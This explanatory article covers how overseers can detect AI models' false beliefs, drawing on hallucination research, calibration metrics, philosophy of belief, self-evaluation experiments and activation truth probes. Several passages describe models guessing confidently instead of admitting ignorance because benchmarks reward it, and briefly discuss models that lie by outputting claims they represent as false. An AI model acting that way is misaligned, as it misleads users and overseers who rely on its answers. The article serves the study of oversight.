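# How an overseer can find an AI system's false beliefs when the system gives no sign of error

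## What does it mean for an AI system to be wrong without any sign of it?

Language models are AI systems that produce text. They answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for people who often cannot check every result, and some of what they produce is false. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Many hallucinations come with a warning sign, such as a hedge, a contradiction or a low stated confidence. Others look just like correct answers, and an overseer has to find them without such signs.

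In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three widely used models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and reported the answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. DeepSeek's model gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong (Kalai finished in 2001).

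ChatGPT's answer, taken alone, shows no sign of being wrong. The title suits a machine-learning researcher, the year is off by only one, and the sentence contains no hedge. A reader could catch the error only by checking the answer against another source, such as the dissertation itself or the other two answers, since the three cannot all be right.

A *false belief* is a false claim that a system treats as true in its answers and actions. Calling it a belief does not settle whether machines have minds. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, obtained from a source independent of the system being judged, which here is the dissertation's title page. The *oversight layer* is the people, institutions and software that judge a system's outputs and can act on those judgements. A *confident error* is a wrong answer given with high stated confidence. An *internal error signal* is any difference between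 a system's right and wrong answers in its stated confidence, output probabilities or activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs).

### Lies, guesses and sincere false beliefs

An AI system can produce the same false sentence in different ways. When it lies, it represents the truth internally but outputs something else. When it guesses, it registers doubt internally but doesn't express it in its answer. When it sincerely holds a false belief, nothing in the system registers doubt.

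Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong. Any one of these dates would look like a fact the model had stored, and only the disagreement among them shows that it was guessing.

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' tendency to guess instead of abstaining to the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever *p* is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main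 benchmarks. If a wrong answer lost three points, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence.

That remedy works on guesses because the system already registers doubt that it can report. It does nothing about a sincere false belief, since a system that registers no doubt will answer under any scoring rule. To deal with lies, the overseer has to find where the system represents the truth, or remove whatever rewards the system for concealing it. A system with a sincere false belief has no concealed truth to find, so the correction has to start from evidence outside the system. An overseer who mistakes one of these problems for another will waste effort, for instance by searching a model's internals for a right answer that was never in them.

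A model can seem certain of a wrong answer, even to a question it usually answers correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues collected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then added a harmless preamble to the same questions, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the model now answered wrongly. They measured the model's certainty in several ways, including the probability it assigned to the first token (word or word fragment) of its answer, and set a cut-off at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's certainty was above the cut-off for between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers. In a similar analysis in *HACK* (2025), the range was 9% to 43%.

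These small open models, with at most 27 billion parameters, could answer correctly under one wording but gave a wrong answer under another without showing doubt. By these measures of doubt, at least, the wrong answers were not guesses. Describing them as lies would call for evidence that the model was representing the right answer when it gave the wrong one, and the experiment was not designed to provide that. Simhi and colleagues also deliberately excluded errors where the model is certain of a wrong answer it takes to be true, so their percentages don't estimate how common sincere false beliefs are.

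### Calibration and AUROC

If a system attaches a confidence to each answer, an overseer can check whether the confidences match how often the system is right overall, and whether they help to pick out the wrong answers. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence, so nine in ten of the answers given at 90% should be right. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, here a right answer above a wrong one, with a tie counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

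A system can do well on calibration and learn nothing from its confidence about which answers are wrong. Take ten answers, nine right and one wrong, with the confidences arranged in three ways:

| Confidence on the nine right answers | Confidence on the wrong answer | Average confidence | Share right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% each | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 86%, 87%, 88% and so on up to 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.5 |
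| 99% each | 98% | 98.9% | 90% | 1 |

In the top row, calibration is perfect. The AUROC compares the wrong answer's confidence with that of each right answer. All nine pairs tie, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5 out of 9, or 0.5. The overseer knows to expect one error in ten answers but can't tell which answer is wrong.

The middle row shows that confidences can vary without helping to find the error. The average confidence still matches the share of right answers, but four right answers rank above the wrong one, four rank below it and one ties with it, which again gives 4.5 out of 9.

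The system in the bottom row is overconfident by almost nine percentage points, but its wrong answer has lower confidence than every right answer. An overseer who checks everything below 98.5% will therefore catch the error. This makes the badly calibrated system better for finding errors, provided that someone has worked out where to put the cut-off, which requires some answers already known to be right or wrong.

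Good calibration does not mean few errors either. For base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have had no further training, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that pushes the other way:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors. The term err_iiv is the share of wrong labels in a test called "Is-It-Valid", which uses an equal mix of valid statements and random plausible errors. The test labels a statement valid if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration at that threshold. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If δ is also small, the model must produce errors at roughly twice the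 rate at which it mislabels statements in the test.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a particular one cannot tell the true date from false ones. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then no longer match the distribution of text it is trained to learn. Later training can change how the model answers, and the incentive to guess arises at that stage.

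### Epistemic and technical means

An overseer can respond to such errors with *technical* methods, which change the system so that it makes fewer errors or indicates when it is uncertain. Examples include better training data and scoring rules that reward declining to answer. An overseer can also use *epistemic* methods, which leave the system unchanged and gather independent evidence about whether its claims are true, as a reader does by looking up the dissertation.

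Neither word seems to have a fixed meaning in writing about AI oversight, and the closest uses draw a different distinction. In *What if AI Knew When to Say "I Don't Know"?* (2026), Kurt Seifried of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, contrasts checks that people add to a model with a model's own tracking of what it has grounds to assert. In *Epistemology and Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Spivack and Jonk (2025) write of "governing the limits of AI knowledge" and survey methods that include both uncertainty calibration and formal verification, which fall on opposite sides of the distinction made here.

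One objection is that many epistemic means are themselves technology. A proof checker is a program, and so is an activation probe, a small classifier that engineers train to read a property such as "represented as true" from a model's activations. If both count as epistemic, the contrast between epistemic means and technology may seem to be only a matter of labels.

Checking an AI system's work differs from training the system to be truthful in what the overseer relies on. Someone who accepts a theorem because a proof checker has passed it relies on the checker and on the statement being the intended one, however unreliable the model that wrote the proof. If they instead accept an answer because developers trained the model to be truthful, they rely on the model. An overseer can use a probe's readings as evidence, but developers can also feed those readings back into training to change the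 system. The probe's later readings may then no longer be independent of what the system learned. Probes are also a borderline case because they give evidence about what a model represents, which may itself be false.

Seifried's own objection is harder to answer. An outside layer that judges evidence and inference starts to look like another AI system, and if it is no better grounded than the model it supervises, it has the same problem. This is true of any layer that only adds another opinion, but the objection is much weaker against a layer that compares the claim with a document or measurement, because the document or measurement provides the grounding. Seifried concludes that models need to track their own grounds for a claim. Philosophers have long studied how far any believer could do that.

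### What a believer cannot report about itself

G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that "It is raining but I do not believe that it is" is an absurd thing to say, although it may well be true. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox*, recounts that Ludwig Wittgenstein heard Moore present the puzzle in Cambridge in 1944 and wrote to him excitedly about it. The sentence is not a contradiction, and it is absurd only in the first person and the present tense. Anyone else can say that it is raining and Moore does not believe it, and Moore can say tomorrow that it was raining and he did not believe it.

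The version that matters for oversight is "*p* is false, but I believe *p*". A speaker who believes this whole sentence believes that *p* is false and also believes that they believe *p*. If they are right that they believe *p*, they hold *p* to be both true and false. If they are wrong about that, the sentence is false. So no consistent believer can hold it and be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* calls such a proposition a *blindspot*, meaning a consistent proposition that may be true and that others can believe, but this believer cannot. It uses the example of polar bears, whose skin is black. You can have good evidence that I wrongly believe their skin isn't black, but that evidence cannot persuade me that I am *now* making that mistake, because once I am persuaded I have stopped making it.

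Asking a language model to list the false claims it currently believes has the same problem. A consistent system can withdraw a claim, but it cannot correctly report that the claim is false while still believing it.

The essay *Wittgenstein was wrong* objects that people do not fully drop a belief the moment they recognise it as false. The objection also applies to language models. The models that Simhi and colleagues tested gave a right answer in one setting and a wrong one in another, and a system like that could correctly deny in one conversation what it relies on in the next. Moore's paradox restricts believers only to the extent that they are consistent. An inconsistent system's contradictions could help an overseer find its false beliefs, but someone still has to compare the two conversations.

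A believer can know that some of its beliefs are false. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines the writer of a long book who believes each of its statements, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Readers have found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer sensibly admits in the preface that this one must contain some too. That admission is the negation of "*s*₁ and *s*₂ and … and *s*ₙ", so the writer now holds *n* + 1 beliefs that cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively answers that the example shows that each belief is rational but doesn't show that the whole set is. He admits an unwelcome consequence, that the writer must change some beliefs to have a rational set. Many later philosophers have preferred to say that a set of beliefs can be both rational and inconsistent.

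The encyclopedia connects this with Moore's paradox. "At least one of my statements is false" amounts to saying that either I falsely believe *s*₁, or I falsely believe *s*₂, and so on through the last statement. Each alternative is a blindspot for the writer, but the writer can believe the full statement on excellent evidence.

Makinson's argument doesn't depend on probabilities, but they help illustrate it. A system that is 99% confident in each of a hundred unrelated claims should put the chance that they are all true at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It should therefore expect at least one error, though it has no more reason to doubt any one claim than any other. This is the same situation as in the top row of the table, with a longer list. The blanket disclaimers that models attach to their answers have the same problem. Seifried observes that models constantly produce phrases such as "This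 may not be accurate", and that the difficulty is knowing when they are warranted. Like the preface in Makinson's argument, a disclaimer on every answer is probably true but doesn't help the overseer identify which answers are wrong.

If an AI system used its own judgments to vouch for its general reliability, it would be assuming the reliability it was trying to show. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines arguments of this form, using human sense perception as its main case. Suppose you try to show that perception is reliable by checking many perceptual beliefs and finding that 97% were true. To check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, you look out of the window, which also relies on perception. If you use a camera instead, somebody still has to look at the photograph. The argument is *epistemically* circular, because you have no right to its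 premises unless you already trust perception. It is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, since the conclusion is not among the premises.

Alston held that the track record can still justify trust in perception, provided that perception is in fact reliable and that a perceptual belief needs no prior proof of that reliability to be justified. But the track record cannot persuade anyone who really doubts the source. In a later passage, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he conceded that crystal-ball gazers could defend themselves in the same way. The argument therefore does not separate sources that deserve trust from those that do not, which is a serious problem for an oversight layer because its job is to separate them.

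The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the fault with a driver called Roxanne, who has no idea whether her fuel gauge works. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she credits the gauge with a flawless record. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*. A gauge stuck at "full" would have the same record, so the record is no evidence that hers works. Similarly, if a developer has a model mark its own answers by consulting the same stored beliefs, a perfect score is no evidence that the answers are right.

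*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) describes a shorter route to the same mistake, which it calls self-verification. Raymond visits an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. A knight or a knave would certainly say yes, while a fool would do so half the time. If Raymond began by thinking the three types equally likely, the answer should raise his confidence that the stranger is a knight from 33% to 40%, and only because a fool is less likely to say yes.

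Barnett argues that Roxanne and Raymond share a more basic fault. He holds that nobody is justified in trusting a source on any matter, including questions about the source itself, without prior reason to think it reliable. If he is right, an overseer who lacks such a reason should not rely on a model's answers about chemistry any more than on its answers about its own accuracy.

Stewart Cohen discussed the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. He argued that theories without this requirement make knowledge of reliability too easy to get. But if that knowledge must always come first, each source's reliability has to be established through another source, and eventually there are no more sources to use. The overseer's own instruments and archives would then fail the requirement along with the model.

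This problem is less alarming in practice when a source is not what Alston calls *basic*. A source is basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on that same source. Perception may be basic for us. A fuel gauge is not, since a driver can put a dipstick in the tank, and neither is a language model whose answers somebody can look up. The dipstick could also be wrong, but a fault in the gauge doesn't make it wrong, so it can expose a stuck needle. As AI systems take on questions that people cannot settle any other way, their outputs come closer to being a basic source for those questions, and their track record there becomes harder to establish.

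None of these arguments rules out self-correction. A system can notice that two of its claims contradict each other and so learn that at least one is false. It can also redo a calculation or consult a new document, then report the mistake in the past tense, which Moore's paradox allows. A recheck is useful to the extent that it could give a different answer when the first was wrong. A model that learned a false date in training will probably repeat it. The arguments also don't cover what happens inside a system. Moore's paradox limits what a consistent believer can assert, but a model's activations or output probabilities might still differ between its right and wrong answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises some work suggesting that they do.

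## How much do language models register of their own errors?

Language models register some of their own errors and miss many. How many they can catch depends partly on whether the same signal both chooses an answer and rates it. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) works out the mathematics for human decisions, and other researchers have since applied it to language models.

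### Rating an answer with the signal that chose it

Suppose a person watches a pattern that drifts left or right and has to say which. Write *d* = −1 for left and *d* = 1 for right. The person's senses supply a noisy sample, *X*, which follows a normal distribution with mean *d* and standard deviation σ. The person answers "right" if *X* is above zero and "left" otherwise. In a *first-order* model, the same sample also determines the person's confidence. If the two directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the answer is correct:

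$$z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X|/\sigma^2}}$$

Since |*X*| is never negative, *z* is never below 0.5. Say the pattern moves left, σ is 1 and the sample is +0.05. The person wrongly answers "right" with 52.5% confidence. They can be very unsure, but they cannot conclude that they have made a mistake, because any sample that favoured "left" would have made them answer "left".

People notice such mistakes, often at once, so they must have further information. In the simplest case, more evidence arrives after the decision. If a second sample comes in at −0.8, the two together favour "left", and the person's confidence in "right" falls to 18%. In Fleming and Daw's more general *second-order* model, confidence depends on the answer the person gave and on a separate sample, which is correlated with the one behind the decision but not identical to it. The calculation is the same as for rating somebody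 else's answer after seeing the same pattern yourself. If the two samples are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second adds no information and the model becomes first-order again.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) treat the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens of its answer as the first-order signal. They argue that if a model always picks the most probable token, this signal gives it no basis for detecting an error, because no other answer rates better on that signal.

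When a model chooses the more probable of two answers, that answer has a probability of at least 0.5. With more options, the probability can be much lower. A model asked for an obscure birthday chooses among 365 dates, and if it gives the date it chooses a probability of only 1%, that is good evidence that the answer is wrong. A first-order signal such as this probability can therefore mark an answer as doubtful, though it cannot favour a different answer over the one the model chose.

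### What Gemma endorsed

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA, a standard question set. The model had to give a short answer without reasoning and then choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate step, they showed it the question with its own answer and asked for a yes or no on whether the answer was correct. They then asked it the question again. Gemma always output the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

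It got 75.5% of the questions right at the first attempt. When it checked its answers, it endorsed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 740 | 167 | 907 |
| Rejected | 15 | 78 | 93 |
| Total | 755 | 245 | 1,000 |

When the model rejects one of its own answers, the answer is wrong 84% of the time. An endorsement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, since 24.5% of all the answers were wrong before the check and 18% of the endorsed ones still are. An overseer who discards every rejected answer removes 78 errors but also loses 15 right answers, and keeps 167 errors that the model endorsed.

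Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma simply says yes to everything by showing it wrong answers that another model had written to 1,929 of the questions. They presented these as a candidate's answers, some plausible, some clearly wrong and some from an unrelated subject. Gemma separated right from wrong much better than it had with its own answers. On *d′*, a measure of sensitivity on which 0 is guessing, it scored 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for the plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for the unrelated ones. A likely reason is that a model's own wrong answer is the one it rated highest among those it could have written, which makes it the hardest for that model to recognise as wrong.

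Gemma's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, and its token probabilities did so with an AUROC of 0.76, so the model has an internal signal of its errors.

The evidence that part of this signal is second-order comes from Gemma's wrong answers alone. Stated confidence predicted which of them Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.74), but token probability did not (0.48). Stated confidence must therefore contain information that token probability lacks. Across all answers, though, stated confidence was no better than token probability at separating right from wrong, so the second-order signal seems to differ from the first-order one without being more accurate.

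A model's token probabilities do not always track whether its answers are correct. Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, found almost no relation between token probability and correctness in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on school mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.035 over 2,000 samples). Kumaran and colleagues note that sentence length and word frequency also affect output probabilities, which may matter more in a worked solution than in a one-word answer. Cataneo's result covers only one small model on one kind of task, so it does not support a general conclusion.

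Cataneo also put an outside estimate of 25% confidence into the prompt of the version of the model that had received further training. The model reported that figure when ordered to, but gave 65% on average when asked in an ordinary way how confident it was. The stated confidence an overseer reads therefore depends on how the question was put.

### An activation probe that predicts the verdict

Kumaran and colleagues also examined Gemma's activations on the line break after the answer, where the model has processed the question and the whole answer but not yet the request to check it. They trained a probe on these activations, and it predicted with an AUROC of 0.986 whether Gemma would go on to endorse the answer. The best combination of outward signs, such as stated confidence and token probability, reached 0.908. Among wrong answers alone, the gap was wider, with 0.958 for the probe and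 0.715 for the outward signs.

The researchers trained the probe to predict Gemma's yes or no, so the 0.986 doesn't measure how well it detects wrong answers. Even a probe that predicted Gemma's verdict perfectly would label 907 of 1,000 answers as "will be endorsed", including the same 167 errors. An overseer could use such a probe instead of asking Gemma for its opinion, but would miss the same errors. Kumaran and colleagues conclude from the result that the activations hold more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does, but a better forecast of the verdict doesn't establish that. Engineers train other probes to predict whether an answer is true, and this objection doesn't apply to those.

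The activations seem to affect Gemma's verdict. When the researchers replaced the answer in its input with an uninformative average, its ability to detect errors fell almost to zero (*d′* dropped from 1.17 to 0.09). Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, recovered about 74% of the loss. Removing only that activation from an intact run made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

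On a second attempt, Gemma's score rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed its answer to 97% of the errors it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. A separate probe of the activations predicted which of these changes would succeed, weakly in Gemma (AUROC 0.61, over 856 changed answers) and better in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77). No outward sign predicted this. The activations therefore held some information about whether the model could produce a better answer. However, the test covered only answers already known to be wrong, and an overseer looking for errors doesn't know in advance which answers those are.

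Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length may use this signal when they stop to recheck a step, but did not test this. They also barred Gemma from reasoning, which probably made its errors harder to catch.

### Why training produces confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain why a language model's probabilities are fairly well calibrated after pretraining. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down reduces the penalty, so training tends to lower them. They show that their measure of miscalibration, δ, equals the slope of the penalty as these probabilities are scaled up or down. Once training reaches a minimum, the slope is zero, and so is δ.

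Later training has no such pressure toward calibration. In OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, the pretrained model was well calibrated but became noticeably less so after reinforcement learning (training by reward). According to Kumaran and colleagues, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that training on worked examples preserved calibration, while two common reward-based methods made models overconfident. In Cataneo's small model, however, later training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.65 to 0.28.

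Part of the explanation is the grading incentive described earlier, under which a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a published version of the work, adds an example in which this changes how real models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but it scored slightly lower on accuracy than o4-mini.

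Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and the reward model inherits that preference. An invented answer can then score higher than an honest "I don't know". Using another language model as the grader makes this problem worse.

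### Training the signal back in

If later training suppresses doubts that a model still registers, better incentives should lead it to express some of them again. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a first step that needs no retraining. They told the model the scoring rule in the question, for instance that a wrong answer loses one point and that it should decline to answer if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

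The four models tested were among the best available in late 2025, and all of them improved on SimpleQA, scored as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and xAI's Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained less. The models must have had some usable signal of uncertainty that had not been affecting their answers.

The models had too little information about their own errors, or did not use it well. When Kalai and colleagues raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer to three points and then to nine, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. With a penalty of three, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions had told the models to answer only if they were more than 75% confident.

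The researchers also tried a simple filter in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. They report scores with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and subtracting one from the other gives the approximate percentages below.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with filter | Wrong, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
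| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per hundred questions. Most people who rely on the answers would accept that trade, but the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard drops from 71% to 61%. A developer competing for that ranking therefore has a reason to leave the filter out.

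A more direct remedy is to reward calibration during reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues cite one proposal of this kind, *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani and colleagues (2025), which concerns training models to reason about their uncertainty. The general idea is easiest to see with a quadratic penalty, known as the Brier score. The model states a confidence *q* with each answer and loses (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is *p*, its expected loss is

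$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right disappears when the model states its true chance of being right, so stating that chance gives the lowest expected loss. For example, a model that gets 60% of a group of questions right has an average loss of 0.36 per question if it always states 95% confidence, and 0.24 if it always states 60%.

The second term rewards giving different confidence to questions the model is more and less likely to get right, which is more useful to an overseer. Suppose something inside the model separates those questions into two halves, one that it gets right 90% of the time and one that it gets right 30% of the time. Stating 90% for the first half and 30% for the second lowers the loss to 0.15. Training can therefore teach a model to express a difference that it already registers, and perhaps to look for one. If nothing inside the model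 separates the two halves, the lowest loss it can reach is 0.24, by stating 60% for every question. Its confidence would then be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help an overseer locate errors.

The reward also requires a known correct answer to every training question. Penalising the model for confidently stating a falsehood can correct that falsehood or lower the model's confidence in all similar claims, including true ones. Neither outcome teaches the model to recognise other falsehoods it has learned as fact.

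### Errors and abstentions in 2026 models

The newest models recall many more facts than those in the table, and they differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall across fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

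Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered about 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly 57% of the time, which is how the benchmark defines the hallucination rate.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at about 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A model can reach a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate is evidence of a good error signal only when the model also answers many questions correctly.

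Knowing more and knowing when to decline to answer are separate skills. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, ranked first on this benchmark for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*. Artificial Analysis reports that its successor, Fable 5.1, got 67% right with a net score of 43 on the older version of the test, so it answered wrongly, rather than declining, on about 73% of the questions it didn't get right. The older and newer versions of the test are not directly comparable, but the newer one dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so easier questions don't explain Fable 5.2's better figures.

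Progress isn't steady, either. Anthropic reports that when there are no documents to consult, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that on a set of hard questions Anthropic uses internally, the earlier Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%. It got the other 27% wrong, which is about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. As far as the reports specify, the models in all these tests worked from memory or without outside tools. A model that can search will make fewer errors of this kind, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains whenever a search finds nothing.

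### Missing knowledge and learned falsehoods

Averages like these mix errors with different causes, and the cause affects whether an error leaves a trace. When a model lacks a fact, its probability tends to spread over many candidate answers, as with DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls such answers *confabulations* and treats contradictions between attempts as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

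The two-answer filter gives a rough idea of how many errors are like this. It removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because that model had already avoided many doubtful answers by declining a third of the questions. The model's two answers matched on the errors that remained. Some of these errors will be guesses that matched by chance, so not all of them are settled false beliefs.

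Suppose 95 of every 100 training passages on some battle give the wrong year. A well-trained base model will put about 95% of its probability on that year, just as it would on a correct year that appeared equally often. This is because pretraining calibrates a model to its text, whether or not the text is true. Asking again, or asking the model to check its answer, will probably produce the same year. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the first and second answers are almost perfectly correlated samples.

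This argument rests mainly on how training works, and experiments support it less firmly than they support the claim about missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which models repeat errors from their training data, but repeating a falsehood doesn't show that the model registers no doubt about it. Gemma endorsed 68% of its errors, but nobody sorted those errors by cause. Simhi and colleagues left learned falsehoods out of their collection. A cleaner test needs a falsehood whose history the researcher controls, such as one deliberately trained into a model.

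Some errors fit neither description. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, but the correct answer is 1. The question contains the word, so the model was not missing any knowledge, and it is unlikely to have read the wrong count somewhere. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to the way models process text in multi-letter chunks. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. More computation fixed this error without new information, but it could not produce a birthday the model doesn't know.

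A model that has consistently learned a falsehood may still contain some sign of the error. For example, a wrong year for a battle might conflict with the year its general died, and a model that has learned both could register the conflict. Kumaran and colleagues describe work by Orgad and colleagues (2024), who sorted models' errors by how consistently the models repeated them and found that they could predict the type of error from the activations. In some cases the activations encoded the right answer even though the model kept giving the same wrong one.

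## Can reading a model's activations show that a belief is false?

Reading a model's activations can show that it represents a claim it makes as false, which is good evidence that it is lying or playing a role. The method is much less effective at finding sincere false beliefs, because the model represents those as true. Researchers have studied both cases, sometimes by training falsehoods into models and then looking for them.

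### How to build a truth probe

A language model computes a long list of numbers at each layer for every token it processes. A truth probe converts one of these lists into a score for whether the model represents a statement as true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built such probes for Meta's Llama 2 models.

They began with labelled statements that the models almost certainly understood, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations at one layer, on the full stop. They chose that position because copying activations there from a true statement into a false one changed whether the model went on to call the statement true. They then averaged the activations of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and used the difference as the direction of truth:

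$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

Here *x* is the new statement's activations minus the overall average, and a statement that scores above 0.5 counts as true. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for an equal number of false ones. The direction is (2, 0). A new statement at (1.5, 3) differs from the overall average, (1, 1), by (0.5, 2), so θ·*x* is 1 and the score is 0.73. The second number has no effect because its average is the same for true and false statements.

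In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. The models also appear to use the direction. When Marks and Tegmark added one such θ to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false statements, its true-or-false output moved 85% of the way to its output for true statements.

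The model and the researchers were nearly always right about these simple statements, so the results can't show what a probe does when the model is wrong. The model in the earlier example, whose training text mostly gives the wrong year for a battle, will probably represent that year much as it represents the correct years of other battles, and the probe will score it as true. A probe on a second model trained on the same text may well fail in the same way. If instead a model has learned the right year but gives a different one because of an instruction, the probe has a good chance of exposing the falsehood.

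### Negated statements and unfamiliar subjects

A probe is most useful on claims that nobody has labelled, so it has to work on statements unlike the ones it was trained on. Marks and Tegmark recount that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that earlier probes failed on statements containing the word "not", possibly because the probes had learned to detect association. Such a probe would tend to classify "Paris is in France" as true because "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and it would make the same judgment about "Paris is not in France", which is false.

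How well a probe separates true statements from false ones can depend on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds.

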